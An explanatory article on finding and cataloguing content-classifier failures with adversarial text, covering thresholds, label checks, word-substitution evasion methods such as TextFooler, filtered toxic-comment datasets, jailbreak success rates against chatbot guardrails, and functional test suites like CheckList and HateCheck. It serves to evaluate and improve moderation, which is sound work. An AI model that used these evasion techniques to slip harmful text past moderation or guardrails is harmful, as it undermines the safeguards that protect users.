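# Finding and cataloguing the failure modes of content classifiers with adversarial text

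## What content classifiers do and how they go wrong

A content classifier is a model that takes a text or an image and outputs whether it breaks a policy, which is a set of written rules defining what content counts as violating. Often it also outputs a score. Social platforms run classifiers over posts and comments, and AI companies run them over what people type into chatbots and what the chatbots answer. The policies can be long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in Meta's. Classifiers sometimes misjudge whether content breaks these rules.

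Researchers look for a content classifier's mistakes using adversarial inputs, text that someone writes or alters to make the classifier err. They then try to group related errors, since a developer can do more about a recurring pattern than about a single misclassified comment.

### From a comment to a verdict

Suppose someone writes "You absolute muppet" under a stranger's holiday photo, on a site whose policy forbids personal insults. Software splits the comment into tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model takes as input. A common word like "you" is usually one token, while a rarer word like "muppet" may be split into two or three. The model turns the tokens into numbers, combines them through many layers of arithmetic and outputs a score between 0 and 1, say 0.83.

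The site needs a yes or a no, so its operators choose a threshold. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a paper from Meta, write the rule like this:

verdict = violation if P(y = 1 | q) ≥ τ, otherwise no violation

Here q is the input, y = 1 means a violation, P is the model's probability of a violation and τ is the threshold. In their setup q contains an instruction, the policy and the content, and their sample prompt adds the account's name, stated country, follower count and recent posts. They use a validation set, labelled examples kept out of training, to choose a τ that meets some target for errors or costs. The site flags the muppet comment if τ is 0.8 but leaves it up if τ is 0.9.

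A person may review it too. One arrangement is to act automatically on confident verdicts and send the rest to a moderator. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested this with a confidence cut-off of 0.8 on Jev and Laya, two models that accept written rules and return a choice or a probability instead of prose. Jev's confidence was good enough to support selective review in several settings, though it did not consistently match how often Jev was right. Laya's was less useful for telling errors from correct decisions. Bluesky instead divides the work by subject. According to Majumdar and colleagues, software from the vendor Hive handles six of its nine main labels, including nudity and self-harm, and human moderators assign "rude", "intolerance" and "threat". Human moderators would therefore handle the muppet comment on Bluesky.

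### Three types of classifier

The oldest type still in wide use is a small model trained on labelled posts. People label thousands of examples as violating or permitted, and training adjusts the model until its output matches their labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the policy is never part of such a model's input, so the model has to infer the rules from what the violating examples have in common. These classifiers are quick and cheap to run, but they have to be retrained when the policy changes.

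OpenAI's 2022 system, described in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), is a well-documented historical example. Its policy had five categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. There were three subcategories for severe cases, such as hateful content that threatens violence, and the model scored each text separately on all eight. For sexual content, hateful content and violence, the policy also named similar material that was permitted, such as a hateful remark quoted in order to comment on it. Our muppet comment would have fallen under harassment, if it fell under any category.

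Guardrail models are classifiers that screen what goes into or comes out of an AI chatbot. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a set trained on synthetic examples that a model generated from plain-language rules. Under those rules, the chatbot should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, a class in the chemical weapons treaty that includes nerve agents. The term "guardrail" describes what a classifier does more than how it is built, and some guardrails are prompted language models. A classifier that does this job well may do poorly at another. When Majumdar and colleagues ran Llama Guard, a guardrail model from Meta, on random Bluesky posts, it had an F1 score of 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built on. (F1 combines misses and false alarms into one number, and 1 is perfect.) Supplying the platform's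 full policy did not close the gap.

The newest type of classifier is a general language model that receives the policy as a prompt along with the content, so operators can change the rules by editing the policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a general model with further training for this work, writes out its reasoning before the verdict so that developers can see how it reached its decision. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power.

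Large operators in 2026 mix the types. OpenAI uses small, fast models in areas such as biology and self-harm to pick out content for a reasoning model to review. Anthropic similarly has a light classifier screen every exchange and pass what it flags to a stronger one. The light model can be allowed more false alarms because a flag no longer leads straight to a refusal. Anthropic also has the chatbot model itself assess each conversation after it answers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method has exposed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. Meta has used AI to detect abusive posts for years, but its newer tools are built on large language models, and it plans to cut back on outside human moderators, as Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported. Meta's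 *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes the more advanced systems as only beginning to go into use. Perspective API, an older standard for scoring comments on which many publishers and researchers relied, closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A classifier can make two kinds of error. It can let violating content through, which is called a miss or false negative, or it can flag permitted content, which is called a false alarm or false positive. Leaving the muppet comment up would be a miss, and flagging "We watched the Muppet film again" would be a false alarm.

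Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The table shows how an invented classifier performs at three thresholds on 1,000 comments, 30 of which break the policy.

| Threshold | Violations caught | Misses | False alarms | Permitted comments passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12 | 18 | 3 | 967 | 97.9% |
| 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 955 | 97.5% |
| 0.5 | 26 | 4 | 60 | 910 | 93.6% |

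Two ratios summarise each row. Recall, the share of violations that the classifier catches, rises from 40% to 87% as the threshold falls. Precision, the share of flagged comments that are violations, drops from 80% to 30%. The best threshold depends on what a site does with flagged comments. A site that deletes them without review might choose 0.9, and one that sends them all to a moderator might choose 0.5.

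Real systems balance precision and recall very differently. In Majumdar and colleagues' sample of 1,000 random Bluesky posts, the platform's deployed moderation had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12, so it flagged nothing wrongly but missed most of what the researchers judged unsafe. Google's Gemini 3.5, with the policy as a prompt, had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67. A better model can improve both measures, and Gemini beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on both for these posts. Only 2.7% of the posts, fewer than thirty, were unsafe, so these figures are rough.

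Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms at scale. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, with a false-positive rate of 1%. This comparison doesn't count anything that both classifiers miss. At that false-positive rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false alarms. An earlier Anthropic guardrail refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to compute, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) attributes the guardrail's limited use to these two problems.

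Changing the threshold τ has less effect on models that reason before giving a verdict. Liu and colleagues found that these models' scores cluster near 0 and 1, with few in between, because the reasoning has usually determined the verdict before the model outputs it. One of their remedies is to sample several lines of reasoning for the same post and average the results.

### Single failures and failure modes

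A failure case is one input on which someone has verified that the classifier is wrong. A failure mode is a pattern of failure cases that share a cause and can be described in words. Much of the difficulty in this field is in identifying failure modes from individual failure cases.

Early versions of the classifier built by Markov and colleagues labelled the phrase "black women", on its own, as hateful with high confidence. Testers also found high scores for hate and violence on harmless sentences containing words that can refer to race, including a remark about disliking black cats. In these failure cases, the word alone raises the score, however it is used. Correcting the one phrase would have left this pattern in place, so the team added 69,000 synthetic examples, many built from templates that applied the same unflattering description to either a group of people or an object such as a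 blanket. On real traffic, the model's average precision for hateful content (a summary of precision and recall over all thresholds, with 1 as the maximum) rose from 0.417 to 0.551. The diagnosis was therefore at least partly right, although the team says it could not remove the bias entirely.

### Why a good test score can hide them

Developers usually test a classifier on held-out data, which are labelled examples from the same collection as the training data but not used in training. The most common summary of the results is accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, but accuracy is a poor guide when violations are rare. On the random Bluesky posts, a classifier that passed every post would be 97.3% accurate, close to the figure of about 97.6% implied by Gemini's precision and recall.

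Better summary scores such as F1 deal with that problem but still average over the whole test set, so a classifier can fail on every quoted insult with almost no drop in its score if the set contains few of them. Some kinds of violation are very rare. Markov and colleagues found hateful content with threats in 0.017% of sampled user prompts, so a random test set of 10,000 would contain about two examples. Mazzoni and Failla cite earlier work in which functional tests, each a set of cases that checks one named ability, revealed failures that did not show up in overall scores. HateCheck is the best-known example for hate speech.

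Held-out data also share the gaps of the training data. In the 2022 system, a disproportionate share of the hateful training examples came from academic collections of short tweets, and the model learned to give high hate scores to texts containing a "#". This habit would have improved the model's results on a test set drawn from the same tweets. Testers found it by trying inputs from outside the set. Gaps in the training data can greatly reduce performance on real traffic. For self-harm, a version trained on public data alone scored 0.063 on the 0-to-1 summary used above, while one also trained on synthetic and labelled real examples scored 0.621.

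Classifiers also go wrong because people adapt to them. Someone whose insult is removed can misspell it, hint at it or put it in a picture, and an existing test set won't contain the new versions. Meta, in a statement quoted by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, named drug sales and scams as areas where "adversarial actors are constantly changing their tactics". That is a company's description, not a measurement, but the history of chatbot guardrails supports it. Anthropic's first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get forbidden answers out of a chatbot, from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes further adversarial testing that found two classes of attack on those same classifiers, so the 4.4% applied only to the attacks people had tried by then.

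### The steps of discovery

Before looking for failure modes, testers define failure by specifying the policy, the threshold, and whether they are concerned with misses or false alarms. For example, a classifier that gives a violating comment a score of 0.75 misses it at a threshold of 0.8 but catches it at 0.7.

Testers can search for failures by writing cases by hand or by using software to alter an existing text, called the seed. Outsiders often have only black-box access, which means they can submit inputs and see verdicts or scores but can't see the model's internals, and a query budget limits how many inputs they can submit. Where testers look greatly affects what they find. Majumdar and colleagues picked 1,000 unlabelled Bluesky posts that closely resembled posts the platform had already moderated, and judged 34.6% of them unsafe, about thirteen times the rate among random posts.

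Testers must then check each candidate for label preservation, which means that the altered text still deserves the same verdict as its seed. If software changes "You absolute muppet" to "You absolute marvel", the classifier is right to let it pass, so the search has not found a failure. People can disagree about the right verdict even for unaltered posts. Majumdar and colleagues judged that about one in six of the posts Bluesky had labelled were permitted.

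Testers group the verified cases by likely cause, and may arrange the resulting failure modes in a taxonomy, an organised list with rules for assigning new cases. They then measure how often each mode occurs, preferably on fresh cases and with a confidence interval to show the uncertainty. A common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the classifier err. It means little unless the reader knows what counted as an attempt and whether anyone checked the labels. Finally, testers report the results with the policy, model version, threshold and query budget, so that others can repeat the test after the next update.

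## Deciding whether a classifier has really failed

Search software can easily detect whether a classifier's verdict has changed, but not whether it should have. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2025) collects altered versions of toxic comments that toxicity classifiers had let through. In one, software had replaced "imbecile" in "Because Sword is an imbecile!" with "knucklehead". The result is still an insult, so the classifier was wrong to pass it. The classifier was right to pass another comment, in which "incompetent idiots running Seattle" had become "capable geeks running Seattle".

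In symbols, let f be the classifier, x the seed, y the correct label of x under the policy, and u the altered text. Then u is a failure case if

label(u) = y and f(u) ≠ y

where label(u) is the verdict that u deserves. The condition label(u) = y is label preservation. Testers usually also require f(x) = y, because otherwise the classifier was already wrong about the seed. A single query gives f(u), but finding label(u) takes a person, or something that stands in for one.

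The definition also assumes that the label y is correct. Majumdar and colleagues found permitted posts on Bluesky that the platform had labelled as violating. If a search starts from a post like these, every harmless rewording that the classifier passes will look like a miss.

An edit can preserve a text's meaning but change its correct label, and vice versa. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning but can change the right answer for a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English. Changing "You absolute muppet" to "You absolute walnut" alters the meaning slightly, but the result is still an insult. Most automatic checks measure meaning or form, so they only approximate what testers need to know, which is whether the correct label has changed.

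### Raw and valid success rates

Suppose testers make 400 attempts to get violating comments past a classifier, and 240 of the altered comments pass. The raw attack success rate is 240/400, or 60%. Annotators then read the 240 and find that 150 still violate the policy, while in the other 90 the alteration removed the violation. The valid success rate is therefore 150/400, or 37.5%.

Here, 150 of the 240 apparent successes are real (62.5%), but this share can differ a lot between search methods. A method can raise its raw rate by altering texts more heavily. For example, software that replaced every comment with "Good morning" would have a raw rate near 100% and a valid rate of zero.

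### Ways to check the label

The check that takes the least effort is a similarity score. An encoder model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the search keeps u only if its numbers are close enough to those of x. This catches rewrites that change the subject, but changing a single word can reverse the right verdict while barely changing the score, as when "muppet" becomes "marvel". Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found the usual similarity and grammar constraints "highly insufficient" for detecting invalid word swaps.

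Grammar checkers help to remove garbled text, but they don't check whether the label is correct. "U is absolute muppet" is ungrammatical but still an insult. Their results also differ from readers' judgements. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), the open-source checker LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of altered reviews, while readers reported errors in 38.9%.

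A language model can judge the label directly if testers give it the policy and the altered text. But the judge is itself a content classifier and makes its own errors. *LBA* (2026), which describes a word-substitution method, used GPT-4o to check altered texts. GPT-4o matched the reference label on only 91.5% of the unaltered movie reviews, so it would have rejected some texts even if the method had changed no words. The label can also depend on which model is the judge. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of samples, even when both came from the same family.

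Adversarial text makes this worse. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human labellers considered only 1,437 of 6,642 chatbot answers harmful, although an automatic judge had scored all of them as harmful. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did little better than chance. Including only answers that one judge had flagged probably selected cases that are hard for judges, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary text. But an adversarial search makes a similar selection. If it relies on a judge to decide which attempts succeeded, it will collect the judge's errors along with the real failures.

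In one comparison in that study, an attack that tries many variants of a prompt and keeps the most harmful-looking answer had the highest raw success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, as in the example of the 400 attempts. Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, since near-unanimous panels were sometimes wrong. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of the answers could raise a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points.

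Trained annotators are the best reference available for most policies. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) admitted only crowd workers who got at least 85% of the practice examples right. Five of them read each altered text, and the researchers kept it if at least four agreed on a label and that label matched the seed's. The paper's abstract attributes the loss of around 90% of the generated examples to changed meanings and misled annotators. That overstates their effect, because software had already removed 60–80% of the examples for failing to fool other models as well or for having too many changed words. Of the rest, the researchers removed 30–40% for low agreement and another 20–30% because the label had changed. Annotators therefore still rejected about 50–70% of the examples that reached them.

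Annotators are expensive, however, and those who see the seed beside the altered text may read the intended meaning into words that a stranger wouldn't understand. Ordinary readers who haven't seen the seed can test for that. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked 378 people to read short reviews without the seeds, some of them altered by nine word-substitution methods. Readers gave the intended label, positive or negative, to 71.9% of altered reviews and 88.8% of originals, so the alterations account for only about 17 points of the 28-point shortfall. Readers were right 55.4% of the time for two of the methods, which is close to guessing, but did about as well for four others as on the originals. They also suspected that a computer was involved in 60% of the altered reviews, compared with 21% of the originals.

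Ordinary readers can tell whether an insult is still recognisable, even though they can't say whether a comment breaks a 26,000-word policy. This matters because an insult that nobody recognises does little harm.

### Word substitution under stricter checks

By 2020 researchers had published several methods that swap words for near-synonyms until a classifier errs, some with success rates above 80%. Morris and colleagues examined two of them, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, on classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative. In one of its supposed successes, TextFooler changed a film review's "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

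The researchers asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. They didn't ask whether the original and changed texts were similar, because texts that differ by a few words look similar even when their meanings differ. They proposed an average of 4, "agree", as the pass mark. Texts changed by TextFooler averaged 3.28, and those changed by GeneticAttack averaged 2.70.

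They then built a stricter version of TextFooler. It raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of at least 0.98 between whole sentences, and rejected any swap that caused LanguageTool to flag a new error. They had chosen the two thresholds by asking people which changes kept the meaning.

| Reviews | Meaning rating, original method | Meaning rating, stricter method | Success, original method | Success, stricter method |
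|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB films | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp businesses | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences about films | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Success also fell by 80 points or more on two datasets that ask whether one sentence follows from another.

The last column probably understates the valid share of the original successes, because the stricter search never tries a swap below its thresholds, even one that would have kept the label. The result also depends heavily on the word-similarity threshold. On the single sentences, success went back up to 52.9% without that threshold, but only to 11.6% without the grammar check. The true rate for valid alterations probably lies between the two columns, and people would have to read the texts to determine where.

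Differences in constraints also explained why TextFooler had seemed more effective than GeneticAttack in published results. Under the same strict constraints, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often (12.0% against 10.6%), though it needed about 4,400 queries per text and TextFooler needed 27. The classifiers in these experiments are long out of date, but comparisons of search methods can still mislead when the constraints differ.

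### Filtering toxic examples at scale

Zhu and colleagues applied similar checks to content moderation. They ran 25 search recipes against three toxicity classifiers of their own, starting from toxic Wikipedia discussion comments and offensive tweets, and obtained 936,742 altered texts. Their filter removed exact duplicates, then texts with poor grammar, then texts that a trained model classified as unnatural. Finally, it kept only texts that both a prompted Mistral model and a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier labelled toxic. Annotators checked 200 random texts at each stage.

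| Stage | Texts left | Share of raw total | Toxic, by annotators | Natural, by annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 936,742 | 100% | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Duplicates removed | 475,248 | 50.7% | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Grammar check | 425,048 | 45.4% | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Naturalness check | 401,782 | 42.9% | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Label check | 264,672 | 28.3% | 94.2% | 86.0% |

Only 28% of the texts remained. More than two thirds of those removed were duplicates, and annotators considered 88.5% of the raw texts toxic, so the low percentage doesn't mean that the other 72% were invalid.

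The label check removed 34% of the texts that reached it, although annotators thought only 12% of them were non-toxic. Going by the annotators' percentages, about 104,000 of the 137,000 texts it removed were toxic. That estimate is rough because it rests on samples of 200, but the gap is too large to be chance. The Mistral model was right only 76% of the time, and both models had to agree. The removed texts may well include the most valuable ones, because testers are looking for toxic comments that several different models mistake for harmless ones.

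The researchers ran the filtered texts through four moderation systems, in versions that are now old. On the texts derived from Wikipedia comments, Llama Guard missed 77.2%, an open-source classifier called detoxify 36.2%, OpenAI's moderation model 21.7%, and NeMo Guardrails, running on GPT-3.5, 8.9%. About 6% of the filtered texts weren't toxic, so a perfect classifier would appear to miss about 6%, which is close to NeMo's result. But NeMo also wrongly flagged 60.3% of the altered harmless comments.

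Filtering made surprisingly little difference to the results of retraining. The team added equal amounts of filtered or unfiltered text to the training data of two classifiers, then measured the share of filtered test texts that each missed.

| Classifier | No altered texts | Unfiltered texts added | Filtered texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 75.0% | 16.6% | 14.6% |
| detoxify | 54.3% | 22.9% | 23.3% |

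Adding altered harmless comments to the training data mattered more than filtering the labels, perhaps because most of the unfiltered labels were already right. Training on filtered toxic texts alone raised detoxify's false-alarm rate on altered harmless comments from 1.6% to 23.0%, and a balanced mix brought it down to 4.0%. On this evidence, checking labels matters more for counting failures than for repairing them.

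### Unclear rules and wrong reference labels

All these checks assume that label(u) has one right value. Suppose a classifier passes "You absolute muppet, see you Sunday x", and one annotator calls it an insult while another calls it teasing between friends. If the policy permits friendly teasing, the first annotator is wrong, and so is any reference label based on that judgment. If the policy forbids insults whatever the relationship, the classifier has failed. If the policy doesn't mention teasing, the problem is in the policy, and retraining the classifier won't fix it.

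Testers can often tell whether a classifier has really failed by asking which rule supports each verdict. O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, did this with moderation decisions at Reddit, where both work. They had a language model check whether each decision followed from the written rules. In one sample, a moderation model disagreed with the human label 6,760 times. Ordinary scoring would count all of these as errors, but only 19.4% of the model's decisions in those cases had no support in the rules. In the rest, either the human had applied context that the rules don't mention or the rules supported both outcomes.

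That 19.4% probably makes the moderation model look better than it is. The auditor was a language model, with the weaknesses described above, and it accepted any decision that the rules could plausibly support. The evidence that better wording removes some disputes is more convincing. When the same 37,286 decisions were audited against rules at three levels of detail, the share of ambiguous cases fell by 10.8 points as the detail increased. *CoPE* (2025) describes a team that rewrote policies until raters reached at least 0.9 agreement, using mismatched labels to find unclear passages. O'Herlihy and Català defend some vagueness, arguing that very specific rules create loopholes.

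Disputes are common even without adversarial text. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 mostly political or controversial Reddit communities and found that about one in seven belonged to a disputed case. Almost half of those involved a bot, and typically a human restored what the bot had removed, which is more a suspected false alarm than a difference of opinion. Disputes among humans alone made up about 7% of actions.

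Adversarial searches are likely to turn up more texts that annotators disagree on, because altered texts tend to be borderline cases under a policy. Majumdar and colleagues' two annotators initially disagreed on 31 of 1,000 random posts, but on 120 of the 1,000 that resembled posts Bluesky had already moderated. High agreement on random posts is therefore weak evidence that an adversarial test set is labelled correctly.

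### Excluding disputed cases or keeping the votes

Some disagreements disappear on a second look. Majumdar and colleagues' annotators settled 21 of those 31 random posts by discussing them. The annotators in *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, at first gave identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they reviewed their disagreements, corrected mistakes and accepted some differing answers as equally right, agreement was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different readings of the comment.

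One option is to exclude those cases. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of moderation on images with text, drops a case if its label depends on a guess about intent or audience, or on a policy ambiguity that nobody could resolve. This is reasonable if the aim is to show that a classifier is wrong, since that's hard to do when informed people can't agree on the right verdict.

Disputed cases aren't a random sample, so excluding them can skew the results. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a small study with 15 submissions, disputes centred on supposedly harmless items, because some respondents thought a fictional or softened scenario still had harmful intent. If classifiers also struggle with fiction, excluding those items would hide the failure mode. Exclusion can also remove much of the data. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found disagreement on 48.7% of the training posts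 in HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset. Many of those disputes, though, are only about whether a post is hateful or merely offensive, which wouldn't affect the verdict under a policy that forbids both.

The alternative is to keep every vote. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites evidence that disagreement on some language tasks persists however many ratings researchers collect, and describes measures that compare a model's predicted probabilities with the spread of human answers. Using expert raters may not remove the disagreement either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that experts rating mental health answers disagreed because they worked from different professional frameworks. But a site still has to remove a comment or leave it up, and its operators can't learn what their own policy means from a survey of opinions.

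Keeping each annotator's vote lets testers show how much a success rate depends on disputed cases. Suppose three annotators read each of the 240 comments that passed in the earlier example. They all agree that 120 violate the policy and that 60 don't, and they split on the other 60, with a majority calling 30 of those violating. Majority vote gives 150 failures out of 400 comments, or 37.5%. The rate is 30% if none of the disputed comments violate the policy and 45% if all of them do. Reporting that range gives readers more information than dropping the 60 disputed comments and reporting 120/340, or 35%. The 35% is also skewed, because nobody looked for disputed cases among the 160 comments that the classifier caught.

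Individual failure cases need a higher standard. Before a tester presents a comment as proof of an error, the annotators should agree on it and be able to point to the rule it breaks. Comments the annotators disagree on are more useful to whoever writes the policy, who should receive them with the votes attached.

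## Tests written from a list of expected abilities

Labels are easier to settle when testers write each text with its correct verdict in mind. In functional testing, they list the abilities a classifier should have, such as telling an insult from a complaint that quotes one, and write short, clear cases for each. This approach comes from software engineering, where testers compare a program's output with the expected output without looking at its code, so the method needs only black-box access to the classifier.

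### CheckList

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted functional testing to language models as CheckList. A tester fills in a grid whose rows are abilities, such as handling negation, coping with typos or working out who did what to whom, and whose columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known labels. For instance, a sentiment model shouldn't label "The food is not poor" negative. An invariance test changes a detail that shouldn't affect the output, such as the city in a tweet about an airline, and checks that the output stays the same. A directional expectation test makes a change that should have a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet shouldn't make the model rate the tweet as more positive.

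Templates let testers write many cases at once. With ten ways of negating, ten positive verbs and ten nouns, the template "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]" produces 1,000 sentences, such as "I didn't love the food".

In late 2019 the team tested three commercial services that label text as positive, negative or neutral. On sentences like "The food is not poor", Microsoft's service failed 18.8% of cases, Amazon's 29.4% and Google's 54.2%. All three failed at least 90% of cases where the negation came at the end, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". BERT, a research model trained on film reviews, failed 84.8% of these. But it correctly labelled 91.5% of the held-out reviews that contained a negation, presumably because most of them had other clues to the answer.

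The list of abilities seems to matter more than the template tools. In a user study, 18 people spent two hours testing a model that decides whether two questions are duplicates. Those without guidance found an average of 2.2 serious bugs, those with a list of abilities found 5.5, and those who also had the template tools found 6.2, though each group had only six people. The Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service also tried the method, and in about five hours found many bugs they hadn't known about. They had their own benchmark for negation but said CheckList tested it more thoroughly.

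### How HateCheck was built

In *HATECHECK*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied the method to hate speech, which they defined as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. To decide what to test, they reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American NGOs that work on online hate. Several interviewees worried that moderation systems flag people who quote abuse to object to it. The review and interviews produced 59 candidate abilities.

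The researchers cut these to 29 with two conditions. Each test had to work on a single English text, which ruled out images and anything that depends on an earlier conversation. Its cases also needed a clear label, which ruled out humour, because whether a joke is hateful depends heavily on the reader's values.

Of the 29 tests, 18 consist of hateful texts and 11 of harmless texts that resemble them. The harmless texts are contrast cases, meaning each differs only slightly from another text but should get the opposite label. "I love immigrants", for example, differs by one word from a hateful case.

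Of the 3,901 cases, 3,495 come from 460 templates with a slot for a slur or the name of a group, as in "I live with two [group]". The seven groups are women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The researchers wrote the other 406 cases individually.

Ten trained annotators then checked the labels, with five reading each case. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label on 99.4% of cases. The researchers removed the other 22 cases and all cases made from the same templates, because removing only those 22 would have left some groups with fewer texts than others. After this, 3,728 cases remained, 2,563 of them hateful.

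### Why tests need contrast cases

The team tested four classifiers in late 2020 and early 2021. Two were BERT models, each trained on a different collection of labelled tweets. The other two were commercial products, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw and SiftNinja from Two Hat. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on some of the tests.

| Test | Correct verdict | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
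|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong dislike of a group | Hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Direct threat | Hateful | 87.2 | 75.9 | 100.0 | 4.5 |
| Hateful statement, negated | Not hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Objection that quotes hate | Not hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Objection that refers to hate | Not hateful | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| All hateful cases | Hateful | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
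| All non-hateful cases | Not hateful | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |

The negation test contains sentences such as "No [group] deserves to die". SiftNinja scores by far the highest on this test, but it also passed 91% of the hateful cases. A classifier that passed every text would score 100% on negation without any ability to handle it. Perspective has the opposite problem. It scores almost perfectly on threats and dislike, but it also flags the same words in the contrast cases, where the writer is rejecting them.

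Giving credit only when a classifier gets both texts in a pair right adds little information beyond separate scores for the hateful and harmless cases. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) compared the share of pairs that each of four language models got entirely right with the product of the model's accuracies on the original and edited texts. The two figures never differed by more than 0.008.

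Reactions to single words don't account for all of the classifiers' errors. Both BERT models and Perspective correctly passed at least 98% of harmless sentences containing swear words, and they also caught most hateful sentences containing them. They had apparently learned that swearing isn't hate, but not that "no" or a pair of quotation marks can reverse what a sentence does. The results for counter-speech (objections to hate) are especially awkward for a platform, because deleting these posts silences the people arguing with the abusers.

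Functional tests give less information about the cause of an error. The two BERT models had the same architecture, but the first correctly classified 34.9% of the template cases about women and 71.0% of those about disabled people, while the second correctly classified 52.3% and 37.1%. Different training data probably explains that difference, but it may not explain the failures on negation, which both models shared.

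### Adapting the tests to other languages

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the suite to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish, with 36,582 cases in total. It kept the definition of hate, the templates, the contrast cases and most of the tests. Native speakers with experience of hate speech research adapted the English cases instead of translating them literally.

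Some things had to change:

- The team dropped the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents.
- Spelling tests designed for the Latin alphabet didn't suit Arabic or Mandarin. Arabic got a test for the chat alphabet that writes it in Latin letters, and Mandarin got one for characters replaced by others that sound the same.
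- One slot for a group's name was not enough in languages with gender and case. German templates need different forms of the same name depending on its role in the sentence.
- The seven protected groups vary. Women appear in all ten languages, but lower-caste people only in Hindi.

The labels are less certain than in the English suite, because the three annotators who read each case disagreed with the intended labels more often. The team's language experts attributed most of the disagreement to annotators not following the guidelines, so they kept every case and published the votes. They may be right, but they were overruling annotators who were checking their work.

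The team tested a multilingual model it had trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts. On negated hate, the model scored below 50% in all ten languages, from 10.0% in Hindi to 43.6% in Mandarin. On counter-speech that quotes hate, it scored from 10.3% in Arabic to 61.4% in Polish. The cases aren't translations of one another, so small differences between languages mean little.

### How newer models score

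Large language models at first improved mainly on the hateful cases. Das, Pandey and Mukherjee (2023), in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection*, found that GPT-3.5 had an F1 score of 0.997 for hateful English texts and 0.786 for harmless ones. In almost every language, it got fewer than half of the counter-speech cases right. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), the smaller open models Llama 3, Mistral and Flan-T5 still wrongly flagged 77% to 94% of counter-speech that quotes hate.

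Commercial services had similar weaknesses. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five of them, using four datasets. The services flagged too much counter-speech and missed too much implicit hate, which relies on coded messages.

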